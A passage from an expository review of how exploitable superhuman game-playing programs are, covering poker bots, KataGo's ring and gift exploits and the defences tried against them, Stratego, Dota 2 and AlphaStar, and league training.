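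or 1 mbb/h, where 1.64 is the factor for 95% confidence. Against a strategy less exploitable than that, even the perfect opponent would have at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime's play behind. The calculation also fixed the value of the game within narrow limits, since with perfect play the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h.

Cepheus still won comfortably against ordinary opponents. When its makers put it on a website, even the most skilled fifth of regular visitors lost 87 mbb/h to it.

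### No-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em is far larger than limit hold'em because players can choose the size of their bets. The competition version has more than 10^160 decision points, so programmers had to simplify the bets as well as the cards, and they could not compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling instead built a crude attacker called "local best response". It has access to the target's strategy, which it uses to keep a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the target might hold, updated after every action. It estimates how much it would win with each possible bet, assuming nobody bets again, and makes the bet with the highest estimate.

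This simple attacker won more than 3,000 mbb/h from each of the four competition programs it played, at least four times the loss from folding every hand. Slumbot, which placed second in 2016, lost 4,020 mbb/h to the attacker, while third-placed Act1 lost 3,302, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in direct play.

The attacker won most of this money with bet sizes that the programs had prepared for, which suggests that their main weakness was how they grouped hands. To check, Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. With those sizes, the attacker lost 536 mbb/h, even though an exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent could have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403, so the choice of bet sizes for the attacker could by itself make an exploitable program look safe.

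Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, was designed to deal with both weaknesses. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm) describes a "blueprint" strategy, computed in advance from a simplified version of the game, that was detailed for the early betting rounds and approximate for the later ones. When a hand reached the later rounds, Libratus built a more detailed version of the rest of the game and solved it during play. It fitted the new solution to the blueprint so that an opponent shouldn't gain by steering the hand into that part of the game.

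The early betting rounds still had gaps, because the blueprint covered only some bet sizes and Libratus rounded other bets to one of those sizes. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four professionals, who looked for such gaps and shared what they found. Each night, another part of the program picked out bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint, calculated responses to them, and added these to the blueprint.

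The Gradient's *Libratus* reports that the program won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, or 147 mbb/h. A margin that large over so many hands is very unlikely to be luck, and is good evidence that four experts couldn't exploit the program within three weeks. But it doesn't measure exploitability. Polaris had also beaten professionals, although its exploitability was 235 mbb/h. The professionals couldn't inspect Libratus's strategy, as a local best response calculation would have, and any gap they found could be gone the next morning.

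The two methods of repair also differ in how well they generalize. The overnight additions helped only with bet sizes close to those somebody had already tried. Solving the later rounds during play let Libratus respond to bets nobody had anticipated, so an attacker couldn't get around this repair just by choosing a new size.

DeepStack, another 2017 program, also re-solved the game as it played, and its developers did test it with local best response. The attack failed to win with any of the sets of bets they tried. This result is markedly different from those for the 2016 programs, but the same attack had also failed against the program with few bet sizes until the attack was given the right bets to choose from.

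### Attackers that learn

Local best response depends on rules of thumb specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues built an attacker that instead uses a neural network and a tree search, and trained it against a fixed copy of the target. In games small enough to compute the best response exactly, the attacker usually won at least 95% of what the best response would win.

The learned attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h) against a reproduction of Slumbot. Local best response had won at most 763 mbb/h when it could bet in every round, but about 4,000 when Lisý and Bowling let it bet only in the last two. The learned attacker needed less knowledge of poker than this hand-tuned version, but it exposed much less of Slumbot's weakness. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý later won 1,774 mbb/h from Slumbot with a method that solves a few moves ahead and assumes perfect play after that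 (*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, 2024).

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go programs modelled on AlphaZero. The weaker program won only 23% of its games against the other but was less exploitable, losing about 20% of games to the attacker while the stronger program lost 40%. They then started the attacker's training against a weakened target that examined one position per move, and worked up to the normal 800. The retrained attacker won about 90% of games, which showed that the earlier figures had reflected the attacker's limits far more than the targets' strength.

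Exploitability is even harder to measure in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. The methods used to find exploits in poker require a probability for every hand the opponent might hold, and no computer can store one for every Stratego arrangement. Most evidence about Stratego programs therefore comes from matches, and its value depends on whether the opponents had the chance and the incentive to look for exploits.

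DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games online in 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that its opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, or even a program at all, so they had no reason to look for a repeatable weakness. They add that most of the best players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they had an interest in criticizing DeepNash, but the losses are on record. They asked for a match against DeepNash, and DeepMind replied that the program's code no longer worked.

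Their own program, Ataraxos, faced a more demanding test. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played it 20 times over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him, and he received $100 for each win on top of his fee. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen. In Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, he played 50 games against a version without search and then 50 against the full program. Both versions used the same method to choose their opening arrangements. He lost the second series by more than the first, so anything he had learned did not make up for the full program's greater strength.

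Ataraxos learned through self-play, with damping to prevent cycles. A penalty kept its strategy close to random play early in training, then weakened over time as the updates became smaller. When the team relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast and then became predictable, which often made it easy to exploit. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

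Plain self-play risks cycling, but it can still produce very strong programs. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used it for an online strategy game with hidden information, and their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They got better results from a running average of the network's parameters than from its latest values, though averaging parameters carries no guarantee comparable to that of averaging strategies. The scores against humans don't show how the program would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

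### What makes a proof possible

The result for Cepheus depended partly on limit hold'em being a two-player zero-sum game, in which an equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees this protection, because two opponents' combined actions can make a player lose more than either opponent could alone.

Limit hold'em is also small enough for a computer to cover every decision point, both in training and in the check afterwards. Each player has at most 1,326 possible hands, so the check can cover all of them at once. The rules list every action an opponent can take. No such list exists for attacks on a language model that reads email, and nobody can calculate an opponent's best response to it in the same way.

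The tester must also be able to see how likely the program is to take each action with every hand it might hold. This is easy with Cepheus because its strategy is stored. A program that calculates its strategy during play can also be tested if it can supply these probabilities within minutes, but the test takes far more computing.

Scoring in chips also helped, because a poker program with a small flaw loses only a little to its best response. Researchers could therefore follow the decline in exploitability from 298 mbb/h to less than 1 and see which changes worked. Games that end in only a win or a loss, such as Go, don't provide this gradual signal.

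Heads-up limit hold'em is *closed*. The evidence is an exact calculation that covers every possible opponent, so it doesn't depend on how hard anyone has tried to beat Cepheus.

Based on Libratus, heads-up no-limit hold'em is *untested*, because the professionals stopped looking for weaknesses when the match ended and no one has published an attack on the final version. Slumbot would count as *open*, at least to an attacker who can read its strategy, but it belongs to the older generation of programs that Libratus was built to improve on.

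## Why have superhuman Go programs stayed exploitable?

Go is too large for the exact calculations that settled limit hold'em, so researchers test the robustness of Go programs, mainly KataGo, by training other programs to beat them. From 2022 to 2024, KataGo's developers trained it on the exploits researchers had found, but researchers kept finding new ones that won a large share of games against it.

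### The rules behind the exploit

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group and removes it from the board. An empty point that a group encloses is an eye. An opponent may be able to fill one eye but can't fill two at once, so a group with two eyes can't be captured.

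If one group encloses another and neither has two eyes, each player races to fill the other group's liberties. The group with fewer liberties usually loses. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each player then scores a point for every stone of theirs on the board and for every empty point that only their stones surround.

The cyclic exploit sets up a capturing race. The attacker makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones link up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot escape, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that this estimate often fell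 sharply only one move before the capture.

### How the attacker learned

KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. A tree search uses the network to look ahead, and the number of positions it examines before each move is called the number of visits. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues built an attacker with a network similar to KataGo's but randomly initialised, and trained it by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo repeatedly. It learned only from its own side of each game, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When an ordinary Go program searches ahead, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The attacker queried KataGo's network for those predictions instead. This required no access to the network's internal parameters, so anyone with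 a copy of the program could have done the same.

Like Timbers and colleagues, the team started the attacker against easier opponents, in this case early versions of KataGo. Whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more visits.

The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring. At the end of a game, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The rules that KataGo trained under skip this step, so every stone left on the board counts. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones that humans would consider dead over the rest of the board. KataGo, far ahead under human scoring, passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost most of its territory because the attacker's stones were still there. This pass exploit took 0.13% of KataGo's training compute to find and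 won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search.

The team added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The pass attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The team repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker learned to use the ring.

Training the second attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 processor), which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo did better with more search, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where one move takes over an hour on a fast home computer. The attacker used 600 visits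 per move and did no better with more.

### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman Go programs from other teams. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to novices, so it should not have won any of these games. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team calculated that someone who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the world's best 250 players.

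The attacker was also at a disadvantage in these games because it predicted its opponents' replies as if it were playing KataGo. *Human games* gives the same caveat for the attacker's losses to Tony Wang, the novice on the team, some of which may reflect bad predictions as well as weak play. But other novices also beat the attacker during the month that the team left it running on a public server.

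People have used the exploit against other programs more successfully than the attacker did. Pelrine learned it by studying the attacker's games, then beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The weakness is therefore common to a family of programs trained in much the same way, and a person can exploit it without a computer's help.

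### Training on hand-made positions

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began repairing the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

The repair worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when KataGo had only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It then won 47% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

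Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much training on ring positions. Their first new attacker, which didn't use a ring, beat the December network in 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the roughly 64 that the team considered enough for superhuman play.

This gift exploit depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had been effectively dead survives. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's collection of example games, finds no valid reason for KataGo to give up the two stones. The sacrifice wouldn't help KataGo even without the superko rule, and KataGo's network receives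 an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Deeper search reduces this mistake more than it reduces the mistakes with rings.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift exploit and from a newer ring attacker to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network still lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits to an attacker that built larger, oblong rings. Training this attacker took 3,671 GPU-days, of which 3,378 had gone into the 2023 attacker it started from. Updating the old exploit therefore took about 290 GPU-days, compared with about 8,000 for KataGo's own training between the two networks.

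### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then tried a defence that needed no hand-composed positions. They started from the undefended 2022 KataGo and its original attacker. In each round they trained the defender until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

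Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But after nine rounds, the final attacker still won 42% of its games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could train against.

As a separate check, the team trained a new attacker from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings. It never played the defenders from earlier rounds, but it also learned a ring exploit. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. The original attacker had progressed easily from low visits to high ones, so the nine rounds of training made a successful attack harder to find. Exploits still remained, since the ninth-round attacker won 42% of its games.

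The defended program also got worse at ordinary Go. The 2022 network it started from beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo. This looks like the robustness tax that Gleave and colleagues describe, though a different mix of training games might have reduced it.

### Replacing the network

All the programs that had lost to the ring exploit probably used convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A vision transformer can pass information between any two points in a single layer, so it might handle a ring that stretches across the board.

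Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this kind from scratch by self-play. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates the program as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and the program won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The program misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

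The table shows the attackers' win rates at three levels of search. The training compute includes what was used to train any earlier attacker from which the new one started. A dash means Tseng and colleagues' main comparison has no figure.

| Network attacked | Exploit | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | ring | 2,223 | – | 97% | – |
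| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 3,378 | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 1,865 | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,476 | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 3,671 | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, ninth attacker | 7,337 | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, new attacker | 1,401 | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | ring | 2,632 | – | – | 78% |

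Attackers did better against KataGo's May 2024 network than against its December 2023 network, although the later one had trained on more exploits. Some of the difference may be luck in the search for an attack, since each figure comes from one or two training runs. Even so, the results give no sign that KataGo was steadily becoming safer.

The defences partly worked. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute compared with finding one. In the nine-round experiment, defenders with at least 16 visits generally beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary of the work, reports that the new attacks took more compute to find than the attack on undefended KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust,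 if someone finds a faster way to produce the attacks.

All the defended programs still make mistakes that are elementary by human standards. An amateur can stop any of the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring first. A human expert can carry out several of the new attacks by hand, including the one against the vision transformer. Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that such vulnerabilities "will be difficult to eliminate".

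### A wrong rule for counting liberties

In comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu proposed an explanation of how KataGo misjudges rings. A convolutional network can't process a large group in one step, so Wu suggests that it counts the group's liberties by passing running totals from each stone's position to its neighbours, layer by layer. If the group is a line or branches like a tree, the totals stop at the ends. In a ring, they can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties again.

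For example, suppose KataGo's ring has 6 liberties, the group inside has 4, the two groups share none, and it is KataGo's turn. KataGo needs 4 moves to capture the inner group, and the attacker needs 6 to capture the ring, so KataGo can play elsewhere twice and still win the race. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice and gets 12, KataGo would seem able to play elsewhere eight times, but after the third time it can no longer save the ring.

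To count liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of those it had already included, which is harder to learn. Ordinary games rarely require this. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He was more than 70% confident that the problem comes from combining convolutional networks with rare examples, even if some details of his explanation were wrong.

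Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, KataGo's error disappeared. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek objected that nobody had reverse-engineered the network, so any account of its reasoning was guesswork. Wu replied that his theory was "definitely" not proven. But he had watched KataGo's predictions of who would own each point at the end of the game while he changed one feature at a time, and the large errors appeared only when he completed a ring.

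Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activity was similar in layer 25 but clearly different in a few parts of layer 26, and training on ring positions changed those same parts. These results are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but they don't establish that the network counts liberties twice.

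In the forum discussion, Wu also said he had tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo when the weakness first became known, in about 2020 or 2021, and found the same errors. Developers therefore knew about the misjudged positions at least a year before the attacker existed. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the weakness to win games before the attacker did. As with chess engines that misjudge fortresses, the harder part was steering a game into a position where the error mattered.

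### Convolutional networks or narrow training?

Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The vision transformer's defeat shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. But that program had only 563 GPU-days of training, just over 1% of what KataGo's May 2024 network had received. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

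Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that transformer layers help to some extent against the ring attack. They trained two small networks on a million games by strong human players. One was convolutional, and the other, called ResTNet, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played the original ring attacker 30 times from each of 24 openings that already had a ring on the board. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and ResTNet lost 23.9%.

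ResTNet also predicted more accurately who would end up owning the stones in the ring, with a mean squared error of 1.07 against the convolutional network's 2.58. The correct values were +1 or −1, so always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. On average, ResTNet's predictions about rings were therefore no longer confidently wrong, but they were still unreliable.

Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet only against a fixed attacker that had trained against a different program. The vision transformer also did well in that kind of test, losing 2.5% of games to the original attacker, but an attacker trained against it then won 78%. The ResTNet result therefore shows that the program handles ring positions better, but not how well it would withstand an attacker trained against it.

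Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same strength and blind spots. If that opponent never tries to capture a ring, the program gets no practice at defending one. Ordinary self-play, unlike the regret minimisation used in poker, gives no guarantee against such gaps.

Self-play is probably not the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged the rings. Dangerous rings are rare in human games too, so the likelier cause is a shortage of examples, which can arise with or without self-play. This evidence is only suggestive, since the network was small and may have lost some of its games because it played weakly in general.

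A few more examples of ring attacks aren't enough. In the nine-round experiment, the defender played almost a fifth of its training games against attackers that built rings, and it still lost to the next variant. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside. Human players consider these differences minor and defend against every variant in the same way. The defender seems to have learned the particular rings it met without learning the general rule that makes any ring vulnerable.

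One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* predicted that a program might learn to avoid rings in one corner, then forget this while learning to avoid them in the next, so that the cycle of attack and defence would never end. But in the nine-round experiment, later defenders still beat the early attackers. Tseng and colleagues think this was because the defenders' training data still included games from every earlier round. The defenders stayed exploitable because each repair covered too few attacks.

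Tseng and colleagues propose that future work try training methods that expose a program to a wider range of strategies, including the kind DeepMind used for Stratego. Testing these methods would also help separate the explanations, because researchers could keep the convolutional network and change only the training opponents.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. He started each game with two black stones already on the board, a handicap that gave him a lead worth about 18 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that in the first game his estimated chance of winning briefly passed 99%, but he then made a serious mistake in one corner and resigned.

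Shin won the second game by 4.5 points. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he played a complicated opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error, then cut a large white group in two and won the fight that followed. KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds per move. In the third game, Shin concentrated on securing territory and won by 11.5 points.

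These wins came from ordinary strong play with a head start. Nothing in the accounts of the games resembles the ring exploit. Shin spent months studying KataGo and noticed that it doesn't take desperate risks when behind, which may help an opponent who starts with a lead. But The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he couldn't say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with the same handicap.

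Comparing Pelrine's result with that of the world's best player gives some idea of how much an exploit helps. The best player received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and narrowly won the match. Pelrine, an amateur, gave an earlier version of KataGo a nine-stone handicap and beat it using the ring exploit.

### KataGo's new networks

On 29 July 2026, eight days after Shin's last game, KataGo's training site announced the first official release with support for transformer networks. This changed the part of KataGo's design that Wu had partly blamed for the weakness. The site described the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all of KataGo's earlier networks. The first ones joined the main training run on 25 August. By 15 September the developers reported that training was going well, but that the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of training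 problems. In November a transformer was the run's strongest reliably rated network.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on these networks. KataGo's ratings don't measure how well they resist ring attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which uses a ring-building strategy. The vision transformer's defeat is a reason to expect some ring exploit to still work. But ResTNet's results suggest that the new networks may at least evaluate rings better, and the new networks have also had far more training than the vision transformer or ResTNet.

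KataGo's May 2024 network, the last official one that researchers are known to have attacked, was *open*. An expert could exploit it by hand, and updating an old attacker to beat it took less than 1% of the compute used to train the network. Calling it *costlier* would overstate the effect of the repairs, because the updated attacker took only about 65% more compute to train in total than the original attacker. KataGo has since replaced this network, and no one has reported a new search for exploits, so Go is now *untested* under the definitions used here.

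## What happened to the exploits found in StarCraft and Dota 2 programs?

Within days of getting access to the leading programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two online strategy games, players found repeatable ways to beat them. The developers fixed some of the weaknesses and trained stronger versions, but they ended both projects before anyone had spent long looking for exploits in the final versions.

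### The one-against-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, while small computer-controlled fighters called creeps march towards the enemy base. OpenAI first built a bot for one-against-one games and trained it mainly through self-play. In August 2017 the bot beat several leading professionals. One of them, Sumail, lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable.

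Another professional, Pajkatt, had won a game against an earlier version three days before. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), he bought a magic wand unusually early, lured the bot into a fight and used the wand to heal. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added this purchase to the bot's training.

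OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament try to beat the bot by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Some made newly arrived creeps chase them around the map until dozens were following, while the bot's tower slowly fell. Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot, which helped them get an early kill. A third method, landing several attack spells in quick succession at the start, worked only for very skilled players. The visitors had more chances to try odd ideas than Sumail, who had judged the bot from a handful of games.

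OpenAI expected it could fix each of these exploits as it had fixed the wand. Its more general remedy was to vary the training games at random. When a tester kept beating the one-against-one bot, OpenAI increased this variation and the tester began to lose. But OpenAI then moved on to the five-against-five game, and apparently never held a second public event to see whether a repaired bot would do better.

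### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. It played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. During ten months of training it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

OG's players thought they could have learned to beat the program. In an interview quoted by Irpan (2019), Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if they could play fifty. He thought the program had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision (which parts of the map each team can see).

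OG never got to play the fifty games, but OpenAI (2019) opened OpenAI Five to the public for 78 hours, from 18 to 21 April, to find out how exploitable it was. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in this trial, called Arena, the program won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. That figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, often because it was losing. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

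Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. One team won ten in a row, which left 32 wins for the remaining 28 teams. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the ten-game winners played:

- They avoided large fights, at which the program excelled, and attacked along one of the map's three lanes while its heroes were elsewhere.
- They killed the program's creeps before these reached their base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near, so the program couldn't break through.
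- They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape ambushes and attack buildings.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed, because the program was slow to defend it.

OpenAI had switched off learning for the trial, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a method that worked once could work again. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on human-programmed bots. The results partly support him, since the first human win took 459 games and few teams won more than once. But within four days, one team learned to beat an unfamiliar opponent ten times in a row, much as Sundstein had predicted for his own team.

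Brockman thought more training could teach the program to deal with invisibility. Other weaknesses came from parts that OpenAI had scripted by hand, such as the order in which heroes bought items, and he said training wouldn't change those. OpenAI had announced the program's retirement as a competitor before Arena opened. In May and June it trained a new version, Rerun, which won more than 98% of games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues don't report any trial of Rerun against the public, so it is unknown whether the same approach would have beaten it.

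### MaNa's raids on AlphaStar

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and raise armies, usually one against one. Each picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games and then by playing against other versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each.

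MaNa won a further game, played live in January 2019. AlphaStar was marching a large army towards his own base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. According to The Escapist, the program could have ignored them and won, but it turned the whole army back. MaNa could withdraw and raid again whenever the army left. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that AlphaStar chased his flying transport with three units that can't shoot at flying targets. It could have built one unit of another type to destroy the transport.

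The agent that lost was a new prototype that had to move a camera around as people do, while the December agents could see all the visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says the team had trained the prototype for only seven days. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considered whether the loss came from trouble with the camera, too little training, or flaws that had been there all along, and favoured the first two explanations. Agents with about the same amount of training as the prototype had lost 94% of their games against the ones that beat MaNa in December.

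The December scores are weak evidence against the third explanation. Korzekwa counts eleven agents over the eleven games against the two professionals, so MaNa never met the same agent twice and couldn't apply what he had learned about one in the next game. Korzekwa also found six occasions on which AlphaStar averaged more than 500 actions a minute for over five seconds of combat, and no clear case of a human professional doing the same. Such fast, precise control could win battles despite poor decisions elsewhere.

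### How league training works

For the next version, DeepMind made the search for exploits part of training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a "league" that stores frozen copies of agents during training. Twelve agents, four for each race, learn at the same time, and all start from a network that imitates human play.

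1. A main agent tries to beat everyone. It plays 35% of its games in self-play and 50% against past members of the league, mostly the ones that give it trouble. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and older main agents that it has forgotten how to beat.
2. A main exploiter plays against the main agents to find their weaknesses. If it rarely wins, it can practise on their earlier versions. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, a copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the human-imitating network.
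3. Two league exploiters look for strategies that no member of the league can beat. They play against all past members, and copies of them join the league under a similar rule. Each time, there is a 25% chance that the exploiter starts again.

The league chooses a past opponent B for agent A with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The usual choice of f is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives more weight to opponents that A seldom beats, and a larger p strengthens the effect. Suppose A beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, and p is 2. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays the hardest opponent in 71% of these games and the easiest in about 1%. With nearly 900 players in the league by the end, a uniform choice would have given any one exploiter about one game in 900, too few for the main agent to learn a defence.

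The exploiters don't need to be good players in general. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) compares them to a friend who practises one strategy to expose another player's flaws. Their specialisation shows in the results between league members, where Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone.

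### How robust was the result?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in smaller Protoss-versus-Protoss training runs on one map. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the paper's rating formula, an agent rated 1,824 should beat one rated 1,540 in about three games out of four.

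Another comparison shows that an agent can have a high rating and still be weak against particular opponents. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for self-play mixed with difficult past opponents. But the self-play agent's win rate averaged only 46% against whichever of its own past versions did best against it, compared with about 70% for each of the three methods that used past opponents.

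In the full training run, the main exploiters did worse over time, and the main agents improved against 17 strategies that DeepMind kept out of the league. Both results suggest growing robustness, but neither came from a test against a determined new attacker. The 17 opponents were fixed, and DeepMind regularly reset the main exploiters, so some may have failed for lack of training. DeepMind also penalised agents for departing from human-like play. This kept training close to the strategies people were likely to use, but it may have left undiscovered some stranger exploits, comparable to the ring attack in Go.

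The final AlphaStar played on the public European server in 2019, with a camera view and a limit of 22 actions per five seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of active players with each race. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players.

People could still beat AlphaStar, and some of its losses looked like failures of judgement. Korzekwa examined games from that summer in which players believed they had met AlphaStar. The program walled itself into its base with buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks, and kept to a strategy that wasn't working. He thought these flaws resembled the one MaNa had exploited. MaNa said in October that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

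In November, AlphaStar reportedly beat Serral, one of the world's best players, 4–1 at a fan convention. The score appears in a forum discussion that includes posts by franzji (2019), along with a complaint that Serral couldn't use his own equipment. Another player there, who had watched the published games, wrote that AlphaStar would fall into the same trap repeatedly. This is one player's opinion, which anyone could have tested if DeepMind had kept the program online.

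### An opponent that wins by confusing its target

In the video-game trials, people had to find the exploits. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, instead trained attackers automatically in two-player contests between simulated humanoid robots. The target programs had learned through self-play and were among the best available. An attacker could influence what its target saw only by moving its own body.

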